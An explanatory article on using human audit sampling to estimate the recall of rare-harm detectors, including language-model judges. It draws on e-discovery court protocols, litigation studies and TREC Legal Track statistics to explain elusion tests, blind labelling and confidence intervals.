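# Human audit sampling for estimating the recall of rare-harm detectors

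## Recall, missed harms and why unflagged items must be sampled

Many organisations use software to search large collections for a small number of harmful items. A social media company may run a classifier over its posts to find hate speech, and an AI company may run a language model over chatbot conversations to find requests for help with a crime. Such a detector (or judge, when it is a language model) reads every item and flags a small share as harmful. Its recall is the share of all truly harmful items that it flags.

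Recall is hard to measure because the missed harms are among the unflagged items, which make up nearly the whole collection and have not been read by anyone. The usual remedy is human audit sampling. People read a random sample of items and judge each one, and an analyst uses their judgments to estimate how many harms the detector missed and how uncertain that estimate is. This is difficult when harms are rare. If one unflagged item in a thousand is harmful, someone who reads 2,000 will find about two.

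### One table, four measures

Suppose a detector scans 10 million messages, of which 50,000 are harmful. It gives each message a verdict, and in principle a person could too. We call the person's verdict the audit label and treat it as the truth for now, although people also make mistakes.

| | Person: harmful | Person: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: flagged | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
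| Detector: unflagged | 20,000 | 9,940,000 | 9,960,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flagged: 30,000 of 50,000, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 30,000 of 40,000, or 75%.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful: 50,000 of 10 million, or 0.5%.
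- Elusion is the share of unflagged items that are harmful: 20,000 of 9,960,000, or about 0.2%.

Accuracy, the share of items on which the detector and the person agree, is nearly worthless here, though most people would ask for it first. This detector is 99.7% accurate, but a detector that flagged nothing would be 99.5% accurate, because 99.5% of the messages are benign. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) makes the same point about elusion. If 1% of a collection is relevant to a lawsuit and a review finds none of it, the review has an accuracy of 99% and an elusion of only 1%, and practitioners commonly present an elusion that low as a sign of success.

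The same thing happens with real data. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on CivilComments, an archive of about 1.7 million comments from news sites. Human annotators had labelled the comments for toxicity, and about 100,000 (5.9%) were toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, about 33,000 of which were toxic, so its precision was 58% and its recall about 33%. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have reached 94.1%.

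### Estimating recall from two samples

Precision is easier to estimate than recall because it depends only on the flagged items. An auditor labels a random sample of them and counts how many are harmful. By Grossman and Cormack's estimate, 400 labels are enough to measure a precision of around 70% to within 5 percentage points.

Recall has the missed harms in its denominator, and no amount of labelling flagged items can show how many of those there are. The auditor therefore needs a second sample, from the unflagged items, to estimate elusion. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, give the estimator that combines the two:

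recall ≈ harms flagged / (harms flagged + harms missed)

where harms flagged = precision × number of flagged items, and harms missed = elusion × number of unflagged items.

The detector's owner already knows the number of flagged and unflagged items, so only precision and elusion have to be estimated from samples. In the example, a precision of 0.75 across 40,000 flagged items gives 30,000 harms flagged, and an elusion of about 0.002 across 9,960,000 unflagged items gives roughly 20,000 missed. Recall is therefore 30,000 out of 50,000, or about 60%.

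Nearly all the uncertainty comes from elusion, because the auditor multiplies a tiny estimated rate by an enormous number of items. If the auditor labels 2,000 unflagged messages, each harmful one in the sample stands for 4,980 messages in the collection. The sample will contain four harmful messages on average. If by chance it contains three, the recall estimate is 67%, and if it contains five, the estimate is 55%.

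### Why lawyers met this problem early

In American civil lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, a process called discovery (e-discovery when the documents are electronic). A court can penalise a party that fails to produce relevant documents, so the search aims for completeness, or high recall. The side that requested the documents cannot look through the collection to see what the other side left out, so it has to argue about sampling.

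Lawyers used to read every document. As email archives grew, they turned to keyword searches and then to technology-assisted review. In its common form, people label some documents as relevant or not, software learns from those labels and scores the rest, and people read only the documents with high scores. A US federal court approved the method in 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, and courts in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia followed. More recently, vendors have replaced the trained classifier with a large language model and a written prompt describing what counts as relevant. In the terms used here, the software is a detector and the unread documents are its unflagged items.

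In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron published a study of lawyers and paralegals who searched the documents from a lawsuit over a train accident in the San Francisco area. The searchers had 51 requests to answer, and they kept searching until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents that the searches had not retrieved and estimated that recall was about 20%. Precision was 79%, which probably explains the lawyers' confidence, since most of what they looked at was relevant and they never saw the relevant documents they had missed. Grossman and Cormack similarly conclude that people often mistake high precision for a sign of high recall.

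Low elusion can also be mistaken for high recall. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes a review that selects 100,000 of 1 million documents, with a precision of 55%, and discards the other 900,000, with an elusion of 5%. The review finds 55,000 relevant documents and misses 45,000 (5% of 900,000), so its recall is 55%, not the 95% that an elusion of 5% might suggest.

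The recall estimate also depends on which items count as unflagged. In many reviews the software passes documents to human reviewers, who reject some of them, and a relevant document that a reviewer wrongly rejects is missed just like one that nobody opened. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs and so has an interest in strict checks, gives an invented example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a 2026 post for e-discovery practitioners. Reviewers accept 250,000 documents and reject 750,000, and another 4 million go unread. An auditor who samples only the unread documents and assumes every accepted document is correct estimates recall at 76%, while one who samples all three groups estimates it at 37%.

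Most of that drop comes from Forrest's high assumption that 40% of the rejected documents were really relevant, but ACEDS also reports a real case in which the recall estimate fell. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two estimates for one review. The review tool reported 100% recall because a sample of the discard pile contained no relevant documents. An expert who labelled a random sample of the full collection, without knowing how the review had treated each document, estimated recall at 64%.

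### What a simple random sample costs

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, whatever its content or score, so an auditor can generalise from the sample to the collection. The estimate will still have some error, and a confidence interval indicates how large that error could be. A 95% confidence interval is computed by a method whose intervals would contain the true value at least 95% of the time over many repeated samples. If 48 items in a sample of 2,400 are harmful, the estimate is 2%, and Grossman and Cormack give the interval as 1.48% to 2.65%.

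That interval is narrow in percentage points but wide relative to the 2% it surrounds. E-discovery protocols often call for a sample of about 2,400 documents because it guarantees a margin of ±2 percentage points of the whole collection. For something that makes up 2% of the collection, that margin is as large as the quantity itself, and for an elusion of 0.2% it is ten times as large. A sensible target for a rare harm has to be relative to its rate, for example "within 20% of the true value".

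Wei and colleagues calculate what such a target costs. With a simple random sample of n items and a true rate of p, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side. Setting that distance equal to 0.2p and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p)/p ≈ 96/p

For a rate of 1%, the formula gives about 9,500 labels. For 0.1% it gives about 96,000, and halving the margin to 10% raises that to about 384,000. A sample of 96/p items contains about 96 harmful ones on average, whatever p is. The margin depends on how many harmful items are found, and nearly all the items labelled to find them are benign.

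The e-discovery rule of thumb for sample size, 400 divided by prevalence, follows the same logic. As Dimm explains in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, the auditor draws documents at random from the entire collection and labels them until about 400 relevant ones have turned up. The recall estimate is the share of those 400 that the review had found. If the review had found 300, estimated recall is 75%, give or take 5 points.

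The 400 is rounded up from 385, the sample size needed to estimate a proportion to within 5 percentage points in the worst case, when the true proportion is 50% (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2, rounded up). All 385 must be relevant documents, but Ahmadia and colleagues note that practitioners often mistake the figure for the size of the whole sample. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 400 relevant documents requires reading about 40,000. Oard and Webber report average review speeds of 20 to 25 documents an hour, so checking one search would take at least 1,600 hours.

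One shortcut to reduce sampling was to estimate the numerator and denominator of recall from separate samples of 385 documents each, 770 in all. Dimm reports that when Grossman and Cormack simulated this at 1% prevalence, the estimates were off by 25 percentage points or more.

For the detector in the table, with a prevalence of 0.5%, Dimm's rule gives 80,000 labels. Sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately would give about the same margin with some 60% as many labels. It would take about 48,000 labels on unflagged messages to estimate elusion to within 20%, and a few hundred on flagged messages to estimate precision. Recall would then lie between roughly 55% and 65%. This is still far more labeling than a team that can label a few thousand messages could manage.

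### When the sample contains no harm at all

When the sample is small and elusion is low, the auditor may well find no harmful items. A clean sample puts an upper limit on the rate of missed harm, but it does not show that the detector missed nothing. If a share p of the unflagged items is harmful, the chance that n random draws are all benign is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

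Under the rule of three, if n labels turn up no hits, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The ceiling is therefore about 1% after 300 clean labels and 0.1% after 3,000. Drug-safety specialists use the rule to bound the risk of a side effect that no participant in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Some calculators give a slightly higher ceiling. For 2,400 clean labels, Grossman and Cormack report 0.15% rather than the rule's 0.125%, because their calculator uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

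Even a low ceiling on elusion can leave recall very uncertain. Suppose the detector missed 20,000 harmful messages and the auditor of the 10 million messages labels 1,000 unflagged ones. There is about a 13% chance that the sample contains none of the missed harms. If it does contain none, the rule of three gives a ceiling on elusion of 0.3%. Across 9,960,000 unflagged messages, that allows for almost 30,000 missed harms, about as many as the detector found, so recall could be as low as 50%.

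## Two court cases: checking what a document search left behind

In January 2018 a federal court in Chicago ordered the parties to an antitrust case over chicken to test their own document searches. The order sets out a sampling plan that estimates recall from 3,000 documents without telling the reviewer which group each one came from. Many e-discovery teams use a cheaper check that samples only the documents nobody read. Data from a lawsuit over a failed Irish insurer show that the two methods can give very different answers for the same search.

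### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The plan is part of the *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois issued in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. Maura Grossman signed the order as special master, an expert whom a court appoints to manage part of a case. She is a lawyer and computer science professor who often publishes with Gordon Cormack.

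The protocol begins once a party believes it has found nearly all the relevant documents (lawyers call them responsive). It then runs as follows:

1. The party divides its collection into three groups: documents that the review accepted as relevant, documents that a human reviewer rejected, and documents that the software excluded, so that nobody read them.
2. It draws 500 accepted, 500 rejected and 2,000 unread documents at random. If people read everything and there is no unread group, it draws 2,500 rejected documents instead.
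3. It combines the 3,000 documents into one sample and removes any sign of their group or earlier coding.
4. A lawyer who knows the case well labels each document as relevant or not.
5. The party scales the results up to the full groups and estimates recall. It gives the other side a table of all 3,000 labels and a copy of every relevant document that the sample shows it had missed, unless the document is privileged.

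The last step extends the two-sample estimate of recall to three groups. The party multiplies each group's size by the relevant share of its sample, then divides the accepted group's result by the total. Suppose a party has searched 1 million documents, with these invented results:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60,000 | 500 | 425 | 51,000 |
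| Rejected by a reviewer | 140,000 | 500 | 40 | 11,200 |
| Unread | 800,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 4,000 |

Recall ≈ 51,000 / (51,000 + 11,200 + 4,000) = 51,000 / 66,200 ≈ 77%

In this example, the reviewers lost nearly three times as many relevant documents as the software did. The usual large-sample approximation gives a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the rejected group, where 8% of the documents are relevant and only 500 were labeled.

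The order treats a recall estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but it sets no pass mark, so a review can be adequate with a lower estimate or inadequate with a higher one. It does not require a confidence interval. The parties must also look at the missed documents. If the sample suggests that many important, non-duplicate documents remain in the rejected or unread groups, the review continues and the party repeats the test. If the two sides cannot agree, the special master decides.

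Grossman and Cormack (2021) explain in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that the recall target is only 70% to 80% because experts often disagree. If one expert read an entire collection and a second expert graded the work, Grossman and Cormack would expect recall and precision of about 65% each. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75%. A recall estimate close to 100% therefore suggests a problem with the grading.

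The protocol has two gaps. First, it defines the collection as whatever remained after keyword searches or other filters, and assumes that those filters lost nothing important. Grossman and Cormack give an example in which keywords keep 70% of the relevant documents, the software finds 80% of those, and the reviewers correctly accept 75% of the ones they see. Recall for the whole process is then 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Second, the labelling is blind but may not be independent, because the party chooses the expert, who may have worked on the original review and may share the other reviewers' idea of what counts as relevant.

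### A second order, with a target margin

In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia adapted the plan for an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers (No. 2:19-cv-00463). Its *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) keeps the blind expert, the 70% to 80% guidance and the meeting between the parties. But it uses only two groups, because it combines the documents that reviewers rejected with those that nobody read.

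The party first labels 300 accepted documents. It then chooses a sample size for the rejected documents that will keep the margin of error on recall within ±3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If that would take more than 2,500 documents, it samples only 2,500.

This target applies to recall itself, whereas the ±2 points of the customary 2,400-document sample apply to a share of the whole collection. But the cap can easily make the target impossible to meet. In the worked example, the rejected and unread documents form a group of 940,000, of which 15,200 (1.6%) are relevant. By the same approximation, a margin of ±3 points would require about 8,800 labels from that group. With 2,500 labels, the margin is about ±5.5 points, slightly worse than under the 2018 plan.

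Part of the difference comes from merging the groups. A random draw of 2,500 from the merged group would include about 370 documents that reviewers had rejected, whereas the 2018 plan guarantees 500. The rejected documents are a small group with a high rate of misses, so labeling more of them is more useful than labeling more of the unread documents.

### The elusion-only shortcut

In many reviews, people read every document before the party hands it over, so the party knows exactly how many documents its reviewers accepted. If it trusts that number, the only unknown is how many relevant documents are left among the unread ones, and one sample will estimate that:

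recall ≈ documents accepted / (documents accepted + elusion × unread documents)

Relativity, which makes widely used e-discovery software, documents this method in *Review validation statistics*. The software draws a random sample of the documents that nobody has coded, and reviewers label them. The procedure treats all earlier human decisions as correct. Relativity says it does not check for human error, and advises customers to run their own quality checks on reviewers.

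A party can reasonably defend the shortcut. It is simple to explain to a judge, and nobody has to reread the reviewed documents. The party can use every label on the unread pile, which is usually the largest group and the only one it knows nothing about. If the reviewers were accurate, the estimate is right.

In the worked example, however, the reviewers were inaccurate. The shortcut gives 60,000 / (60,000 + 4,000), or 94%, compared with 77% from all three groups. It counts 9,000 irrelevant documents as successes and leaves out the 11,200 relevant ones that reviewers rejected.

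A confidence interval does not fix this, because it covers only sampling error in the unread pile. In 2015 the lawyer Ralph Losey proposed a version called ei-Recall, short for elusion interval recall, which calculates recall from both ends of the confidence interval for elusion instead of from a single estimate. Ten relevant documents in a sample of 2,000 give a 95% interval for elusion of about 0.24% to 0.92%, or 1,900 to 7,300 missed documents. The range for recall is then 89% to 97%. This range shows the sampling uncertainty that a single figure of 94% leaves out, but the all-groups estimate of 77% is still well below it.

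Another variant, eRecall, does not rely on a count of accepted documents. Dimm, in *eRecall*, gives the formula:

eRecall = 1 − (relevant documents missed / all relevant documents)

In eRecall, the auditor estimates the number of relevant documents the search missed from a sample of the discards, and the total number of relevant documents from a sample of the whole collection. The method is appealing because neither sample has to contain 400 relevant documents, but Dimm argues that it needs just as many labels as the direct method to reach the same certainty.

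In this example, the direct method estimates recall more precisely than comparing samples from the whole collection and the discards, with the same number of labels. A hypothetical collection has 1 million documents, 10,000 of them relevant. A search selects 15,000 documents, including 7,500 of the relevant ones, so true recall is 75%. An auditor labels 2,400 documents from the whole collection and 2,400 from the discards. On average, the first sample contains 24 relevant documents and the second contains six, which correctly implies 75% recall. But such small counts vary widely between samples, and the margin of error on recall is about ±22 percentage points. With the direct method, the auditor draws all 4,800 documents from the whole collection and calculates the share of relevant ones that the search selected. About 48 will be relevant, and the margin of error will be about ±12 percentage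 points.

This objection applies less to Relativity's method, which does not sample the accepted documents. That method does save labels, by assuming that the accepted and rejected piles contain no mistakes.

A further objection is that the people who label the elusion sample may be biased. They know that every document in it comes from the discards. They have often just finished the main review, so each relevant document they find makes their own work look worse and may create more work for them. Grossman and Cormack compare them to Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner, and failed when the questioner did not know the answer. They argue that if reviewers can guess how someone coded a document before, there is no limit to how wrong the recall estimate could be.

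Blind labelling of all the groups can make the recall estimate less sensitive to how strict the expert is. Suppose the expert in the worked example rejects half of the documents that a more lenient expert would accept. If the expert is equally strict with every group, all three estimates fall by half and recall stays at 77%. In an elusion-only check, the accepted count is fixed at 60,000, so the same strictness reduces only the misses, from 4,000 to 2,000, and recall rises from 94% to 97%. In practice, the effect of strictness will not cancel exactly, because borderline documents are probably more common among the rejected documents. But a reader who does not know a document's group cannot be deliberately stricter with the discards.

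Some courts have accepted these objections. ACEDS reports that the court handling sexual assault claims against Uber rejected an elusion-only plan and required samples of the same sizes as in the Broiler Chicken order. In litigation over insulin prices, a magistrate judge expressed reluctance to impose one side's methods on the other, but found too little support for the elusion-only proposal and ordered the Broiler Chicken method.

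### The collapsed insurer

The best data on the dispute come from Ireland, where the administrators of a failed insurance company sued its former auditors for about $1 billion. The administrators had more than 300 million documents to search and wanted to use software by Grossman and Cormack. They had to show that it was at least as good as a leading commercial tool, so they paid barristers to run the same searches with both.

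*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) is one of several papers that came out of this work. In litigation, the same human decisions are often used to train the software, determine when to stop and grade the result. The paper addresses this problem with two strategies that build blind human judgments into the review itself. Both also change the standard of comparison, testing whether the software's recall matches what people would have achieved by reading every document.

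That is a fairer test than a comparison with 100%, because a full human review would not score 100% either. If a second lawyer would accept only 70% of the documents that the first considers relevant, software that the first lawyer grades at 70% recall has done as well as the second lawyer would have. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) later found that a classifier agreed with an expert slightly more than the reviewers who had trained it did, and they describe this as consistent with the 2024 results.

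In a companion paper, *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the elusion-only shortcut using a subset of 169,000 documents. They merged the other side's requests into ten broad ones, and ten barristers working in pairs used both tools to search for documents matching each request. A search was meant to stop when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

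For the commercial tool, the team ran the elusion test that its maker recommended. The original reviewers labelled the sample, and different reviewers then labelled it again. For six of the ten requests, the team also ran a test on all the groups of documents. An independent reviewer, who did not know the earlier decisions, labelled 1,600 documents that neither tool had selected and 400 from each of ten groups, defined by which tool had selected a document and how people had coded it. The case settled before the team could run this test for the other four requests.

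Harbison, Grossman and colleagues also report results from these tests in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, and some of their figures differ. The table shows the commercial tool's estimated recall from both papers.

| Request | Elusion only, original reviewers | Elusion only, different reviewers | All groups, O'Halloran and colleagues | All groups, Harbison and colleagues |
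|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% | 59% |

According to O'Halloran and colleagues' figures, the original reviewers' elusion test overstated recall for five of the six requests by 16 to 36 percentage points. For request 4, the test gave 40%, below their figure of 54%. ACEDS repeats the five overstatements but leaves out request 4.

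These gaps are good evidence that the shortcut can fail badly, but their exact sizes are uncertain. The two papers give different all-groups estimates, and neither explains why. For request 3, the gap is 20 points using one paper's estimate and one point using the other's. O'Halloran and colleagues say they followed the Broiler Chicken approach, but the formula they print adds up the relevant documents in the samples without scaling each sample to the size of its group. If they calculated recall that way, the estimates could be far off. Their team also included the inventors of the competing tool, although that matters more for comparing the tools than for comparing the tests.

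The recall estimate for request 10 can be checked without the all-groups test. Barristers using the commercial tool read about 23,700 documents and found 34% relevant, or about 8,000. They estimated recall at 89% with an elusion test, which implies about 9,000 relevant documents in all. Barristers using the other tool read about the same number and marked 98% relevant, or about 23,500, before they ran out of time. Harbison and colleagues noticed that people were more willing to accept a borderline document when most of the documents around it were relevant. For the 89% to be correct, this effect would have to account for more than 14,000 of the documents marked relevant.

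Both sets of reviewers read the same elusion samples, so chance in drawing the samples cannot explain any difference between their results. On the second reading, estimated recall fell from 89% to 15% for request 10 and from 91% to 40% for request 9. If the request 9 sample had about 2,400 documents, which O'Halloran and colleagues call a typical size, the original reviewers marked roughly two of them relevant and the new reviewers roughly 24.

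Across all ten requests, the new reviewers' labels led to lower recall in only three. They led to higher recall in six, because the new reviewers found fewer relevant documents than the original ones had. Harbison and colleagues argue that elusion reviewers have an incentive to find as little as possible, but these results don't clearly show that the original reviewers were protecting their own work. A new reviewer who knows that a sample comes from the discards is independent but not blind, and may expect to find nothing. The two sets of reviewers may also have had different ideas of relevance.

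Plenty of evidence supports the second explanation. Each barrister also read 10% of a partner's documents, after the same briefing. Most pairs agreed on more than 80% of these shared documents, but one pair agreed on only 56%. In another review, one barrister was still marking every document in a batch relevant when a colleague's rate at the same stage had fallen to 3%. Three pairs used a four-point scale instead of yes or no, and many of their disagreements were large. On request 4, partners were at least two steps apart on a fifth of the documents. Lawyers from the firm running the case checked some of the shared documents and disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

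A vague request makes the elusion test especially easy to pass. Request 6 had an ambiguous definition, and its two elusion-based recall estimates were 98% and 100%. Harbison and colleagues believe the definition let reviewers justify calling almost anything in the sample irrelevant.

### One expert as the yardstick

A reader who labels documents blind, without knowing earlier decisions, can still be wrong. The Redgrave study of June 2026, in which an elusion sample suggested 100% recall and a blind sample 64%, also tested how consistent its expert's labels were. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it bore on whether a company had complied with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so merely mentioning opioids was not enough.

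*Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's blog by Keeling, who co-wrote the study, describes the two reviews. In one, a 24-person team worked with software that learned from their decisions. In the other, a lawyer wrote instructions for Relativity's generative AI tool, which then labelled the documents. The first took about 1,123 hours of human work and the second about 18. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the results of either review, and found 73 relevant.

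The AI tool's recall on those 73 relevant documents was 88%, and the team's was 64%. Cormack and Grossman give 95% intervals of 78% to 94% for the AI tool and 52% to 75% for the team, which are wide because there were so few relevant documents.

In the second test, the researchers took 151 documents that the AI tool had flagged but the expert had called irrelevant, and showed the expert the tool's reasoning and citations. The expert changed ten of them to relevant. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR*, an analysis for the legal technology press, that the expert moved six more to "borderline". If the ten changes were correct, the first blind reading had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%.

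Cameron points out two weaknesses in this test. Nobody asked the expert to reconsider any of the 73 documents already marked relevant, so the test could not find documents wrongly marked relevant. And no second expert reviewed the changes, so it is unclear whether the AI tool's reasoning was right or merely persuasive.

The selection also favours the AI tool, because the expert reconsidered only documents that the tool had flagged. Each change to "relevant" therefore gives the tool another success. Adding the ten would raise its recall from 64 of 73 (88%) to 74 of 83 (89%). The team's recall, 47 of 73 (64%), could fall as low as 47 of 83 (57%) or rise as high as 57 of 83 (69%), depending on how many of the ten it had accepted. This review could not find any relevant document that both the expert and the tool had missed.

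The expert and the review team also disagreed about which documents were relevant. Cormack and Grossman, who reanalysed the study's data, report that the team rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, while the expert rejected 61% of those that the team considered relevant. The overlap between the expert's and the team's judgements, which is the number of documents both called relevant divided by the number that at least one did, was 0.32. In earlier studies of professional reviewers, overlap ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. Even when a single expert judged the same documents at different times, it was only 0.60 to 0.81.

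This affects the comparison between the two reviews. The study counted a document for the team only if the software selected it and a reviewer then accepted it, whereas it counted every document that the AI tool selected. Cormack and Grossman compare them on equal terms:

| | AI tool | Learning software |
|---|---|---|
| Recall if reviewers must also accept the document | 59.5% | 64% |
| Recall if the tool's selection is final | 88% | 97% |

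Most of the AI tool's apparent lead in recall therefore comes from not having reviewers who disagreed with the expert. But the learning software reached 97% by selecting about three quarters of the documents, and Cormack and Grossman think a court would probably consider that too expensive. They developed rival software, which the paper recommends, but the effect of the reviewers is clear from the study's own data.

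### Auditors who know the verdict

Someone who audits a language-model judge by reading only unflagged items is in the same position as an elusion reviewer. The auditor knows the judge labeled every item benign, and will find almost nothing harmful. For the detector in the first section's table, a sample of 2,000 unflagged messages contains about four harmful ones. A tired reader could easily dismiss two of them, which would raise the recall estimate from 60% to 75%.

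Mixing the groups, as in Broiler Chicken, solves part of this problem with little extra labelling, because the auditor already needs about 400 labels on flagged messages to estimate precision. At a precision of 75%, shuffling those messages in with the 2,000 gives a pile with about 300 harmful messages, and the reader cannot tell from a message's presence in the pile whether the judge flagged it. The auditor must also hide the judge's score and written explanation, and any formatting that differs between the two groups. The mixed pile has a far larger share of flagged messages than the collection does, so after labelling, the auditor separates the groups again and scales each group's results to that group's size in the collection.

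An independent audit also needs a reader who did not write the judge's instructions or label its training examples. Someone who did will tend to miss the same cases as the judge, even when the verdict is hidden. If the auditor later reopens disagreements with the judge, the Redgrave test suggests including both the items only the judge flagged and those only the auditor flagged, and having another person settle them without knowing which label came from the judge.

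The auditor also has to decide whether the recall figure describes the judge alone or the platform's whole process. On many platforms a human moderator reviews flagged items and dismisses some. A harmful message that the judge flagged and the moderator wrongly dismissed counts toward the judge's recall but not the platform's. An audit of the whole process therefore needs a sample of dismissed items, as the 2018 order requires for documents that reviewers rejected. An audit of the judge alone should count dismissed items as flagged.

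Some messages will be too ambiguous for the reader to label. Relativity counts a skipped document in an elusion sample as relevant, so that skipping cannot improve the result. The same rule would be strict for rare harms, because one skipped message among the 2,000 would lower the recall estimate from 60% to 55%.

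## The TREC Legal Track: confidence intervals for recall

Most of the margins of error given so far come from a large-sample approximation, which becomes unreliable when a sample contains only a handful of missed harms, as samples in audits of rare-harm detectors usually do. The most useful study of this problem came from the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched the same documents for the same mock lawsuit, and the organisers estimated each team's recall.

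### One sample for several searches

In the track's interactive task, each document request had a "topic authority", a lawyer who decided what counted as relevant. Teams could question that lawyer for up to ten hours. Each team then had to sort the entire collection into relevant and not relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, by Oard, Hedin and colleagues, describes the first year of this design, when four teams searched 6.9 million documents from tobacco companies. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes the second, when eleven teams searched 569,034 emails from the energy company Enron.

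The organisers wanted one set of labels to serve every team, so they grouped the documents by which teams had retrieved them (flagged them as relevant). Four teams make 2⁴ = 16 possible groups, from the documents that all four retrieved to those that none did. The organisers drew a random sample from each group for law students, lawyers or professional reviewers to label. They then scaled up the results to estimate the number of relevant documents in the full group, as the Broiler Chicken protocol later did. A team's estimated recall is the number of relevant documents estimated for the groups it retrieved, divided by the number estimated for all the groups.

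The group of documents that no team retrieved was always by far the largest, and the organisers sampled it thinly to label more of the documents on which the teams disagreed. For a 2008 request about retail marketing campaigns for cigarettes, this group contained 5,708,286 documents, and the organisers sampled 1,625 of them, or about one in 3,500. They found 60 relevant documents in the sample, which gave an estimate of more than 200,000 in the group, over a quarter of the estimated total for the request.

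Thin sampling caused more trouble in topic 201 of 2009, a request for messages about a type of commodity deal. In that topic, 562,971 messages were not retrieved by any of the four participating teams. The organisers labelled one in 292 of these, compared with about one in eight of the rest. The sample of 1,927 unretrieved messages contained one relevant message, which therefore counted as 292 of the estimated 1,524 relevant messages in the collection. The University of Waterloo had retrieved about 1,185 relevant messages, so its estimated recall was 78%. The estimate would have been 96% if the sample had contained no relevant messages and 65% if it had contained two.

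### Why the estimate is skewed

Because these jumps are uneven, the recall estimate is too high on average. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example of a search that retrieves 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves 100,000 unretrieved, 3,000 of them relevant. True recall is 1,000 out of 4,000, or 25%. An auditor labels 100 documents from each group.

Suppose the retrieved sample contains exactly 50 relevant documents, as it should on average. Each relevant document in the other sample stands for 1,000, and the possible results are:

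| Relevant in the unretrieved sample | Chance | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 33% |
| 3 | 23% | 25% |
| 4 | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 17% |
| 6 or more | 8% | 14% or less |

The sample contains three relevant documents on average, and a sample with exactly three gives the true recall of 25%. A sample with two raises the estimate by 8 percentage points, while a sample with four lowers it by only 5. If the sample contains none, the estimate is 100%. The average estimate over all possible samples is therefore 31%.

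Webber finds that the bias grows when recall is low, when relevant documents are rare among the unretrieved ones, or when the sample is small. The bias is milder in the first section's audit of 10 million messages, where a sample of 2,000 labeled messages from the unflagged pool gives an average estimate of about 62% when true recall is 60%. The uncertainty around any single estimate is a much larger problem.

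### From two samples to an interval

To compare ways of calculating that uncertainty, suppose the auditor of those messages labels 400 flagged messages and finds 300 harmful, then labels 2,000 unflagged messages and finds four harmful. N₁ is the number of flagged messages, n₁ is the number of those labelled, and r₁ is the number labelled harmful. N₀, n₀ and r₀ are the same counts for unflagged messages. The observed rates of harm are p₁ = r₁/n₁ and p₀ = r₀/n₀, and the estimated numbers of harmful messages are H₁ = N₁p₁ and H₀ = N₀p₀.

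The crudest method, which Webber calls the naive binomial, treats recall as an ordinary proportion of the harmful items in the samples. The audit found 304 harmful items, which gives a margin of about ±6 percentage points. This method works if the auditor samples flagged and unflagged messages at the same rate. Here the auditor labelled one in 100 flagged messages and one in 4,980 unflagged messages, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the four harmful messages in the unflagged sample.

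The normal approximation allows for the different rates. It starts with the variance of each estimated number of harms (the square of its standard error):

V₁ = N₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ × (1 − n₁/N₁)

V₀ = N₀² × p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ × (1 − n₀/N₀)

The last factor in each line shrinks the variance when the sample is a large part of the group. A standard rule for combining errors then gives

standard error of recall = √(V₁H₀² + V₀H₁²) / (H₁ + H₀)²

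and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the audit, this is 60% ± 24 points, or 37% to 84%.

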